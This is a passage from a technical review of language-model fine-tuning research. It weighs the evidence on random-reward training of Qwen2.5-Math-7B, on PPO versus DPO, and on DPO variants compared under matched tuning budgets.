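\;\;\,0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho_t \le 1+\varepsilon,\\
-1 & \text{if } \rho_t > 1+\varepsilon.
\end{cases}$$

Clipping pulls tokens back towards their old probability, but a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to cross the upper limit. That is impossible, so clipping can only push it upward. A token that starts at 0.02 crosses its upper limit at 0.024, so clipping can also push it back down. Only likely tokens therefore drift upward, and the model does more of what it already tended to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that meant writing code, which happened to help.

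In the experiments, the average probability of the model's tokens rose with clipping and stayed about level without it. Random rewards produced a gain of about 21 points with clipping and no reliable gain without it. However, the runs without clipping are weaker evidence than they appear. In two of the three versions, Shao and colleagues avoided clipping by changing the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch. Those runs made one-eighth as many updates, which could also explain why they did not improve. The third version removed the clip from the code, and its results varied widely between seeds, with some runs reaching high accuracy.

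Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper (June 2025), but they present the clipping bias as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

### Memorized test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the gain from random rewards on MATH-500 but attributed it to contamination of the test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a set of problems released after the Qwen model, neither model completed any. The Qwen model had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems during its original training, probably with their solutions.

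Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained the model on them. Correct rewards improved the results steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards soon ruined the model's performance. They conclude that random rewards had only helped the model recall answers. They accept the clipping bias as the mechanism, but think it amplifies memorized solutions rather than the useful habit of writing code that Shao and colleagues propose.

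The memorization is hard to dispute, but the arithmetic experiment does not isolate its effect. The new problems are long calculations with answers to many decimal places, such as 6490.42220471333. They differ from MATH-500 in difficulty and style as well as novelty, and Wu and colleagues had to replace the right-or-wrong reward with a graded one because the model rarely got an exact answer. Writing code without running it also helps little with such problems. If random rewards work by reinforcing good habits, they would probably fail here too.

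Shao and colleagues' own results provide some support for the memorization account. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, training with random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 edition, released after the models' training data ended, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. However, each edition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

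### Runs that improved without clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and largely the same settings, and found that the clip never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Several runs without clipping improved, while some with clipping got worse. Clipping consistently made the model's output less varied, and variety increased without it. Accuracy could rise in either case.

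They also calculate that the ordinary part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and infer that clipping cannot provide a useful signal. This argument is less convincing than the experiments because it compares only sizes. Under random rewards, the ordinary part averages out to zero, but a bias does not. Over $n$ independent terms, noise grows like $\sqrt{n}$ and a constant bias grows like $n$, so a bias 17 times smaller than the noise matches it after about $17^2 \approx 290$ terms. A small bias from clipping could therefore still matter over a full training run.

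Chen and colleagues cite a Llama model trained on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as evidence against memorization. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, which may have been trained on the same test problems as the larger one, did not improve in the same way. The Llama result shows that the effect is not confined to Qwen, but it is poor evidence against memorization because Chen and colleagues note that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

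Their alternative explanation is that strong models benefit because random rewards harm them less. If $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, accurate rewards would give the correct answers a total advantage of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, before dividing by the standard deviation. The average loss from random rewards is the same amount. With 16 answers, that is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model loses less. But the loss always cancels the full advantage, so under random rewards the correct answers have an average total advantage of zero. The calculation can explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not why they improve.

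Chen and colleagues also describe work by Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) still treats the question as open because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

The claim that random rewards can raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 is fairly secure, since Wu and colleagues reproduced it, but the cause is not settled. For readers of other papers, the cause may matter less than the size of the effect. A new reward that raises this model's score by 20 points has done no better than random rewards, so the gain doesn't count in its favor until it has been compared with a random-reward run under the same settings.

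None of the random-reward experiments used human feedback. Memorized answers are less of a concern when judges compare open-ended replies, because there is no single answer to recall. The clipping argument does not depend on where the rewards come from, so it could apply to the noise in a reward model's scores. But Shao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, while RLHF normally includes a penalty that would limit drift towards outputs the model already tends to produce. An RLHF team could measure the remaining effect of clipping by shuffling the reward model's scores among the answers to each prompt and training again.

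## The comparison of PPO with DPO

PPO has many more settings than DPO, so any comparison of the two depends on how well the researchers set up PPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO and reported that, with almost no tuning, DPO was at least as effective as PPO. A year later, two other teams found that PPO performed better.

### The PPO baselines of 2023

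Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and the quality of the PPO baseline differed a lot between tasks.

The PPO baseline was strongest in the sentiment task, where GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews and a classifier supplied the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues ran PPO at four KL targets and DPO at four values of $\beta$. They also improved an off-the-shelf PPO implementation by normalizing rewards and tuning it further. DPO achieved higher reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with PPO runs trained directly on the classifier's scores. The conditions suited DPO, because its preference pairs came from the same model it started from.

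In the second task, the models summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The paper gives DPO's settings for this task but not PPO's learning rate, batch size or KL penalty, so readers cannot tell how well PPO was tuned.

*Direct Preference Optimization* had no working PPO model for its dialogue experiment. It tried a PPO model trained by others, but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which that model beat a base model. It instead compared DPO with "best of 128", which generates 128 answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and described this method as a rough proxy for PPO. DPO performed about as well as the proxy.

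The DPO paper therefore provides evidence that DPO outperforms PPO on a small sentiment task, weaker evidence on summaries, and very little evidence about PPO in dialogue. Other researchers have cited it in support of broader claims. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) cites it as evidence that PPO performs worse, one paragraph after noting that PPO is sensitive to its settings.

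### Three changes to PPO

ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO, while the best results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO. Xu and colleagues suspected that this was because academic versions of PPO were not very good, and they looked for ways to improve them.

Their baseline used a batch of 64. They added advantage normalization, then a larger batch (their default is 512), and finally a reference model that slowly follows the model in training:

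$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-m)\,\theta.$$

The KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point when the reference model is fixed. If the reference model moves during training, the penalty only limits how fast the policy drifts, so the policy can end up much further away. The paper's list of PPO settings omits $m$, so the speed of that drift is an unreported choice.

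The ablation uses a 7-billion-parameter model for dialogue and a 34-billion-parameter model for two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. The dialogue column gives the score from a reward model that was not used in training. The APPS columns give the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved, and the last column allows a thousand programs.

| Version | Dialogue | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
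|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

On introductory problems, normalization adds 20.1 points, the larger batch 4.2 and the moving reference model 2.1. On CodeContest, the gains are 7.7, 4.2 and 1.8. Xu and colleagues nevertheless credit the larger batch with the most significant benefit. That would make sense if they meant the gain over the supervised model, since on introductory problems normalization only brought PPO back to the supervised model's score. They added the changes in only one order, and the larger batch might have added more if it had come first. Separating the three effects would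 require testing all $2^3 = 8$ combinations.

The dialogue column is more surprising, because PPO would have beaten DPO there without any of the three changes. Together they raise PPO's score by 0.012, and DPO scored 0.611.

### Results on dialogue, safety and code

PPO's lead is smaller on the other dialogue measures. GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts and preferred PPO's on 42 and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. If the ties are excluded, two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time. Human raters preferred PPO's answers in 45% of comparisons and DPO's in 29%.

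For safety, Xu and colleagues used a data set in which annotators had marked each answer as safe or unsafe and had also chosen the more helpful one. In the main results for Llama 2, PPO's answers were safe 99.5% of the time and scored 1.69 for helpfulness. DPO's were safe 95.8% of the time and scored −2.86. (A released model called Beaver defines zero on the helpfulness scale.) These two models learned from different data, however. Tables elsewhere in the paper allow closer matches:

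| Preference pairs and starting model | PPO: safe | PPO: helpful | DPO: safe | DPO: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, general supervised model | 99.5% | 1.69 | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| All pairs, model also fine-tuned on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| No pairs with two unsafe answers | 92.6% | 5.88 | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer | 94.9% | −8.04 | 95.8% | −2.86 |

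The main results use PPO's scores from the top row and DPO's from the bottom row. PPO does better than DPO on both measures in the first three rows. DPO does better in the last, where PPO had learned to refuse questions because its reward model scored only safety. In the two filtered rows, the methods may have started from different supervised models. No DPO result comes close to PPO's result in the second row, so PPO's advantage on this data set looks real. But the abstract's statement that PPO can surpass other methods "in all cases" holds only if one can choose the data separately for each method.

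The gap between PPO and DPO is largest in the code results. The reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise, so it was verifiable and did not come from human feedback. On APPS, Xu and colleagues compared PPO with an iterative form of DPO, which trains on pairs the model generates itself. On introductory problems, PPO scored 29.4%, 36.4% and 44.4% at 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. Iterative DPO scored 20.9%, 33.0% and 34.2%, and the supervised models scored 30.0%, 33.7% and 38.6%. PPO did not improve on the supervised model at the smallest size, and iterative DPO made the model worse at all three sizes.

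On the CodeContest test set, where a model could submit ten programs out of a thousand, PPO solved 22.4% of problems, the supervised model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. After one pass through the data, the DPO model was writing meaningless fragments of code.

A score of zero indicates a failed run, and it is hard to know how much of the failure is due to the method. PPO also failed at first, when the baseline version lowered the score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. A team that stopped there would have concluded that PPO was bad at code, but Xu and colleagues kept working on it until they found a version that did well.

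### How hard each method was tuned

Xu and colleagues also worked on improving DPO, mostly through its data. They tried further supervised training, the two filters, up to four rounds of newly generated answers, and a sweep over batch sizes. For PPO, they tried the three changes and several batch sizes, then kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data. They don't describe selecting a DPO checkpoint this way.

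An appendix reports results for several values of $\beta$ for both methods, although the main list of settings gives only 0.1. On dialogue, PPO scored between 0.629 and 0.720 over four values from 0 to 0.2, and DPO scored between 0.597 and 0.611 over three values from 0.05 to 0.2. On APPS, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 13.0% to 15.1% with PPO and 12.0% to 12.6% with DPO. Every PPO setting beat every DPO setting on both tasks, so a poor choice of $\beta$ within that range cannot explain the result.

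DPO's learning rate is a bigger worry. Xu and colleagues report only one value, $1 \times 10^{-6}$, and Lambert's history of DPO suggests that the learning rate is the setting most likely to make the method look bad. Ivison and colleagues tried three rates for their own models and did best with $5 \times 10^{-7}$, half as large. A lower rate might have fixed the CodeContest run, but we can't tell from one value. Xu and colleagues also report no runs with different seeds.

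Tuning seems unlikely to explain the whole gap on dialogue, where even untuned PPO had a much higher reward score. It could explain much of the gap on code.

### Answers outside the preference data

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer PPO. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one comparison, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$. If the trained model gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

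$$\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

This reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$, whatever the probability of $y_3$. A model that gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.1 and $y_3$ a probability of 0.9 is therefore a perfect solution for DPO, even though nobody judged $y_3$. PPO cannot reach this solution, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO can find every solution that PPO can, as well as some that PPO cannot.

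The second half of that conclusion depends on the zero. A language model gives every answer some probability, however small, and Rafailov and colleagues assume as much in their own theorem. Suppose the reference probability of $y_3$ is 0.001 instead, and the other two share the rest. From the formula for $\pi^*$, PPO's ideal solution also favors $y_3$ over $y_1$ by nine to one if the reward model scores $y_3$ higher by

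$$\beta \log\frac{0.9/0.001}{0.1/0.4995} \approx 8.4\,\beta,$$

which is 0.84 at $\beta = 0.1$. Nothing in the data rules out such an error, since no comparison includes $y_3$. With positive probabilities, then, the two methods have essentially the same ideal solutions. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) likewise treats them as aiming at the same objective under the Bradley–Terry model.

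PPO and DPO can still reach different solutions. PPO generates answers as it trains, so it sometimes produces $y_3$, receives a score for it and is penalized. DPO trains only on the pairs in its dataset. According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), DPO avoids the noise of estimating rewards from samples, but a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

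The theorem shows that DPO can go wrong in this way, but only experiments can show how often. Xu and colleagues built a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers, in which DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers unlikely. Their tests with real models are more persuasive. On APPS, DPO solved 0.24% of problems when it started from a pretrained model and 12.8% when it started from one fine-tuned on similar programs. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1% respectively. This is good evidence that DPO depends more than PPO does on a match between its starting model and its data. The theory alone would give little reason to expect PPO to do better.

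### Algorithm, data and reward model

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares the two methods more evenly. Ivison and colleagues tuned both on the same two data sets. For DPO they tried three learning rates and three values of $\beta$, and for PPO four values of $\beta$, several batch arrangements and up to three passes over the prompts. They then trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with each method on five data sets and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. The supervised model averaged 56.8.

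| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average, a difference Ivison and colleagues report as statistically significant ($p < 0.05$). Differences in individual areas were larger and went in both directions. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.3 higher on safety but 2.5 lower on truthfulness, so someone who cared mainly about truthfulness would have picked DPO.

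The paper gives two scores, 62.2 and 61.7, for what it describes as the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback. That 0.5-point difference is nearly as large as PPO's average advantage over DPO, 0.7 points. PPO won all five comparisons, so it likely has some advantage for this base model, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 data sets, DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Much of that spread came from the Chatbot Arena data, which made models markedly less safe, and the data sets also differed in size. UltraFeedback has both an overall score and separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the better answer by the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall score raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0, which is as much as PPO gained over DPO. A paper that compared two algorithms but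 scored its data differently for each could easily mistake the effect of the scoring for a difference between the algorithms.

Changing the reward model affected performance about as little as changing the algorithm. Increasing the reward model's size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's average score from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through better results on school mathematics. Training the smaller reward model on a broader mixture of data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but PPO's average fell to 61.6. The best $\beta$ also changed with the reward model, so a team that upgraded the reward model and kept its old $\beta$ would have underestimated the benefit.

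Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3 without retuning. In their table, DPO scores 64.1 and PPO, with a reward model of the same size, scores 64.9. They write in one sentence that DPO did better, but this is almost certainly a slip.

An equal tuning budget could mean the same number of runs or the same computing time. On UltraFeedback, PPO took about three days, plus ten hours for the reward model, and DPO took nine hours. If the hardware was the same, an equal number of runs gives PPO about eight times the computing time, while equal computing time lets DPO try eight or nine settings for each PPO run. Both definitions are reasonable, and they could favor different methods when the gap between PPO and DPO is under a point.

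### Defaults tuned for the rival

Researchers usually have more reason to tune their own method than its rival. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, report the opposite situation. Their method, KLQ, trains a model to predict the total reward that will follow each token, and it ties those predictions to the policy:

$$Q(s,a) = \tau \log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + V(s).$$

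Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next token, $V$ is the expected reward from that point, and $\tau$ is the KL coefficient, written $\beta$ in this report's other formulas. DPO uses a similar relation for whole answers, but KLQ generates new answers throughout training. The study compares KLQ with PPO, not with DPO.

Brown and colleagues compared KLQ with PPO using settings from the PPO program in a widely used library, which they say "had previously been optimised for PPO". The two methods reached similar rewards on Reddit summaries and dialogue, with models of about a billion parameters. A tie on settings optimised for PPO suggests that KLQ could win with settings of its own, though two of their checks make that less certain. The library's learning rate was a good choice for both methods, and its value for the setting that controls how far ahead the reward estimates extend was close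 to the best for KLQ. However, PPO had advantage normalization, and they had not found an equivalent for KLQ.

A GPT-4o mini judge preferred KLQ's answers at every KL coefficient tested. Each comparison used only 32 prompts, with the two answers shown in both orders, and the printed intervals cover 80% instead of the usual 95%. Even if all 64 verdicts were independent, a 95% interval would extend about 12 points either way. The results make a reasonable case for further tests of KLQ, but they don't establish that it is better than PPO. The one sentence disclosing where the defaults came from is still valuable, because it lets readers work out which method those defaults probably favored.

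### New answers or a different algorithm

Most comparisons of PPO with DPO change both the loss and the training data, because PPO trains on answers that the current model has just written. The dialogue results of Xu and colleagues give some idea of how much the new answers matter. DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO, which also trains on new answers, scored 0.678, and PPO scored 0.718, so iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap. Iterative DPO also used a reward model to label the new pairs, which may account for part of the improvement. On code, DPO remained below the supervised model even with new answers.

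Later results are mostly consistent with this. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which training on new answers often did better than training on fixed ones, though it argues that training on fixed answers still deserves study because it needs fewer resources. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) used the DPO loss in both arms, but for protein structure prediction rather than language. DPO with new samples reached 0.708 on a measure of structural similarity with a budget of 1,000 scored samples, while DPO on fixed samples stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. These figures are averages over five seeds, but for a single protein, and the study leaves a controlled test of the other settings to future work.

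Some teams still train on fixed data because generating new attempts during training is expensive, as *OffSeeker* (2026) did when it trained a research agent with DPO on about 21,000 fixed pairs. Papers also still commonly use different settings for different methods, sometimes for good reasons. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) trained DPO with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$, and GRPO with a batch size of 512 and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Within each method, it used the same settings for human and GPT labels, so its comparison of the two label sources is fair, but readers can't use its results to rank DPO against GRPO.

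The 2023 claim that DPO matches or beats PPO does not hold in general. Well-tuned PPO probably beats DPO trained on fixed preference pairs, by about a point or less on broad benchmarks and by more on code. It is much less clear whether PPO still wins when DPO also trains on newly generated answers. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would need to give both the same prompts, reward model and supply of new answers, and publish the results for every setting they tried.

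## DPO and its variants under the same tuning budget

DPO's loss takes only a few lines of code, so it is easy to change. By 2026 researchers had published more than twenty variants, including IPO, SimPO, ORPO and ASFT, and the papers that introduced them usually reported an improvement on earlier methods. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) compared DPO and seven variants under similar tuning budgets, and most of the reported advantages disappeared.

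### Three losses on one pair

All of these losses can train on the same data, pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. As before, $s(y)$ is how far training has shifted an answer's log-probability away from the reference model. Write $\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the average log-probability per token of an answer with $|y|$ tokens, and $p(y) = e^{\ell(y)}$ for the matching probability. Then, for a single pair,

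$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_c) - s(y_r)]\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_c) - \ell(y_r)] - \gamma\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\ell(y_c) - \lambda \log \sigma\big(o(y_c) - o(y_r)\big), \qquad o(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}.$$

SimPO drops the reference model, corrects for length, and adds a target margin $\gamma$. ORPO compares log-odds. The first term of its loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer, so developers can skip the separate fine-tuning stage.

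Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −80, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −50. The reference model assigns them −82 and −49. Each method passes a different quantity to the sigmoid. For DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, it is $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$. For SimPO with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, it is $2 \times (-0.8 + 1.0) - 1 = -0.6$, so the pair is ranked correctly, but by less than the margin. For ORPO, it is about 0.34. The parameter $\beta$ multiplies a difference of 3 in DPO and 0.2 in SimPO, so a value that suits one can be far too small for the other.

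IPO keeps DPO's score but minimizes the squared distance between $s(y_c) - s(y_r)$ and a target of $1/(2\beta)$. ASFT keeps ORPO's score but handles the two answers separately, and the preference term in its loss is $-\log p(y_c) - \log(1 - p(y_r))$.

### SimPO's search and DPO's

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared their loss with DPO and seven other methods in four set-ups, using Llama 3 and Mistral models. SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where an automatic judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. (These are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for long answers.)

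They searched the same four learning rates for every method. For DPO they also tried three values of $\beta$, and for SimPO two values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$. If they ran every combination, they tried 12 settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO.

The unequal number of settings probably explains little of the gap. If all settings were equally good, the best of 48 noisy scores would exceed the best of 12 by about 0.6 standard deviations. Gorbatovski and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.8 points on this benchmark, so the larger search would raise the best score by about half a point. R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO, also had 48 settings and scored between 0.6 points below DPO and 2.3 points above it.

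A bigger worry is that DPO's search included no $\beta$ below 0.01. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained on the same two data sets as two of the four set-ups and found that DPO did best at a $\beta$ of 0.003 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 with Mistral 7B. Meng and colleagues also noticed that lowering $\beta$ could help in one of their Mistral set-ups.

The SimPO paper did take more care over baselines than most. It warns that earlier papers may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines, and it publishes the search range for every method, which lets readers count the settings. For one Llama set-up, it chose the sampling temperature that suited DPO and used it for every method. It also says that many variants have no advantage over DPO, and six of the seven other methods trailed DPO in all four set-ups. SimPO's lead does not depend entirely on its extra parameter,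 $\gamma$, since with $\gamma = 0$ it still beat DPO by 1.7 and 4.1 points in the two Mistral set-ups.

### ORPO in two stages

ORPO and ASFT are harder to compare with DPO because they start from a base model and do all their training in one stage. Their inventors saw this single-stage design as a strength. *ORPO* (2024) reports that a reward model scored the method's answers higher than those from supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and that the method's win rate against DPO rose with model size.

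Gorbatovski and colleagues tested both methods in DPO's two-stage pipeline. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the chosen answers, then trained it on the pairs, with and without the fine-tuning term in the loss. DPO scored 23.4 in the same experiment.

| Starting model | Fine-tuning term in the loss | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Yes | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Fine-tuned | Yes | 13.4 | 11.4 |
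| Fine-tuned | No | 24.1 | 16.4 |

ORPO rose from well below DPO to level with it only after its fine-tuning term was removed. Its lead of 0.7 points is within the noise, and it trailed DPO by about two points on two other measures. Starting from a fine-tuned model did not help by itself. A bigger search cannot explain the gain, because the one-stage versions got 24 settings and the two-stage versions without the fine-tuning term got three learning rates.

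This casts some doubt on the ORPO baseline in the SimPO paper. Meng and colleagues started ORPO from a fine-tuned model but kept the supervised loss term, and ORPO scored 12.2 against DPO's 18.2 on the Llama base model. Raising $\lambda$ far enough should have much the same effect as dropping that term, since the preference term then dominates. But Meng and colleagues tried values only up to 2, and Gorbatovski and colleagues only up to 1, which was their best value.

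The result is stronger evidence for ORPO's loss than for ORPO as a complete method, because a developer who adopts the better version has to run the separate fine-tuning stage that ORPO was meant to avoid.

### Adding beta to ORPO and ASFT

The original ORPO and ASFT also have no $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one by multiplying the log-odds:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\beta}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[o(y_c) - o(y_r)]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}^{\beta}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\, o(y_c)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\beta\, o(y_r)\big).$$

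Setting $\beta = 1$ recovers the preference parts of the original losses. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, tuning $\beta$ raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. ASFT reached 87.2%, so it must have been at about 44% before tuning, not far above the 35.6% of the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. On general instructions with the 8B model, ORPO gained 3.5 points and ASFT 8.3.

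ASFT's best $\beta$ on the summaries was 0.001. The main grid for ASFT went no lower than 0.05, and the researchers tested 0.001 only because they extended the grid for this task. Giving each method the same number of tries would not have been enough if the grid had left out that value.

### One grid for eight losses

For the main comparison, they swept at least six values of $\beta$, over a range suited to each loss, and four learning rates from $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1 \times 10^{-6}$. The full set of experiments took 651 GPU-days. The tuning budgets were not quite equal, though. With the 8B model, they tried only one learning rate for SimPO and skipped the lowest rate for DPO and IPO, whose results were already getting worse as the rate fell.

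The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the number of settings, counted from the published grids. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, while a pointwise loss, such as ASFT's, scores each answer on its own.

| Loss | Type | Best, 3B | Best, 8B | Mean of best three, 8B | Settings, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.43 | 26.82 | 26.16 | 18 |
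| IPO | Pairwise | 11.24 | 28.18 | 27.07 | 18 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.56 | 27.65 | 26.99 | 7 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.67 | 28.25 | 25.67 | 24 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.36 | 23.15 | 22.52 | 28 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.33 | 23.21 | 22.51 | 36 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.62 | 23.19 | 22.75 | 24 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.63 | 20.82 | 20.26 | 24 |

At 3B, all eight losses score within 1.1 points of one another, and their confidence intervals overlap. On Reddit summaries, models trained with seven of the eight won between 90% and 93% of comparisons. At 8B, SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points, compared with 3.8 on a similar Llama model in the original paper, though this time DPO had the larger hyperparameter search.

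At 8B, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one, by 5.1 points on average. The pointwise losses got most of the extra settings, 112 against 67, so the size of the search cannot explain the gap, but its range might explain some of it. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest learning rate on the grid, so a lower one might have helped them. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate, so they might also have improved with a higher one.

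The cleanest comparison is between ORPO and ASFT, which finished first and last. They use the same score, length correction and number of settings, but differ in whether the loss compares the two answers.

Some differences within the pairwise group may also be real. With Mistral 7B, SimPO won 22.3% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical queries, while IPO won 15.9%, and their intervals don't overlap. But IPO did better than SimPO on AlpacaEval 2.

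### Seventy groupings and p = 0.014

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the split between pairwise and pointwise losses could be chance. If the type of loss made no difference, the labels would be arbitrary, and any four of the eight losses could equally well have been the "pairwise" ones. The number of ways to choose four is

$$\binom{8}{4} = \frac{8!}{4!\,4!} = 70.$$

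As with the shuffled hurricane names, the p-value is the share of groupings in which the difference between the two groups' average scores is at least as large as in the real grouping.

At 8B, the four pairwise losses are the top four, so no other grouping gives as large a difference, and $p = 1/70 \approx 0.014$, the smallest value the test can produce. With the same top four, a gap of half a point would have given the same $p$ as a gap of five. More test questions would not lower $p$, because the eight losses are the only data points.

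The test also takes the grouping as given. Anyone who ranks eight methods, looks for something that the top four have in common and then runs this test will get 0.014 every time. Gorbatovski and colleagues had less freedom than that, because the formulas determine which losses are pairwise, but they did examine another way of dividing the losses, by the kind of score. They ran the test on four measures at two model sizes. Correcting for even four tests with the usual Bonferroni method would require $p$ below 0.0125, which this test cannot reach. (That correction is probably too strict here, since the measures are related.)

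At 8B, the p-value was 0.014 on all four measures. At 3B, it was 0.057 for the length-controlled win rate, 0.44 for MT-Bench, and 0.014 for the other two. On those two, the pairwise losses still took the top four places, with average leads of about 1.5 points. Separate intervals for each loss can miss a small advantage that a whole group shares.

The repeat with Mistral 7B is better evidence than the p-value. Every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise loss on all three measures, and by then there was less room to adjust the grouping to fit the results.

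### The three best settings

Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged the three best settings of each loss. At 8B, the lowest pairwise average is 25.67 and the highest pointwise average is 22.75, so the gap between the groups does not come from a single lucky setting.

The order within the pairwise group does change, with ORPO dropping from first to fourth because its best setting scores well above its next two. The paper calls ORPO the best overall at 8B, but a reader choosing a loss on that basis would be relying on one run. The check still selects the best three settings, so a grid with more points near the optimum will have a better top three.

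### Why pairwise losses might do better

Adding the same amount to the scores of both answers leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but changes a pointwise one, so pointwise training also adjusts the overall level of the scores for each prompt. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this uses up capacity that the model could use to correct pairs it still ranks wrongly. On this account, the gap between pairwise and pointwise training should appear at intermediate difficulty, because a weak model cannot make the adjustment and a strong one can make it while still learning to rank the pairs.

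They found this pattern in a toy experiment with very small networks, averaged over 1,000 seeds. The explanation is plausible, but they have no separate measure of how difficult each task was for the language models, so they could explain a missing gap by saying the task was either too easy or too hard.

### Fixed pairs and automatic judges

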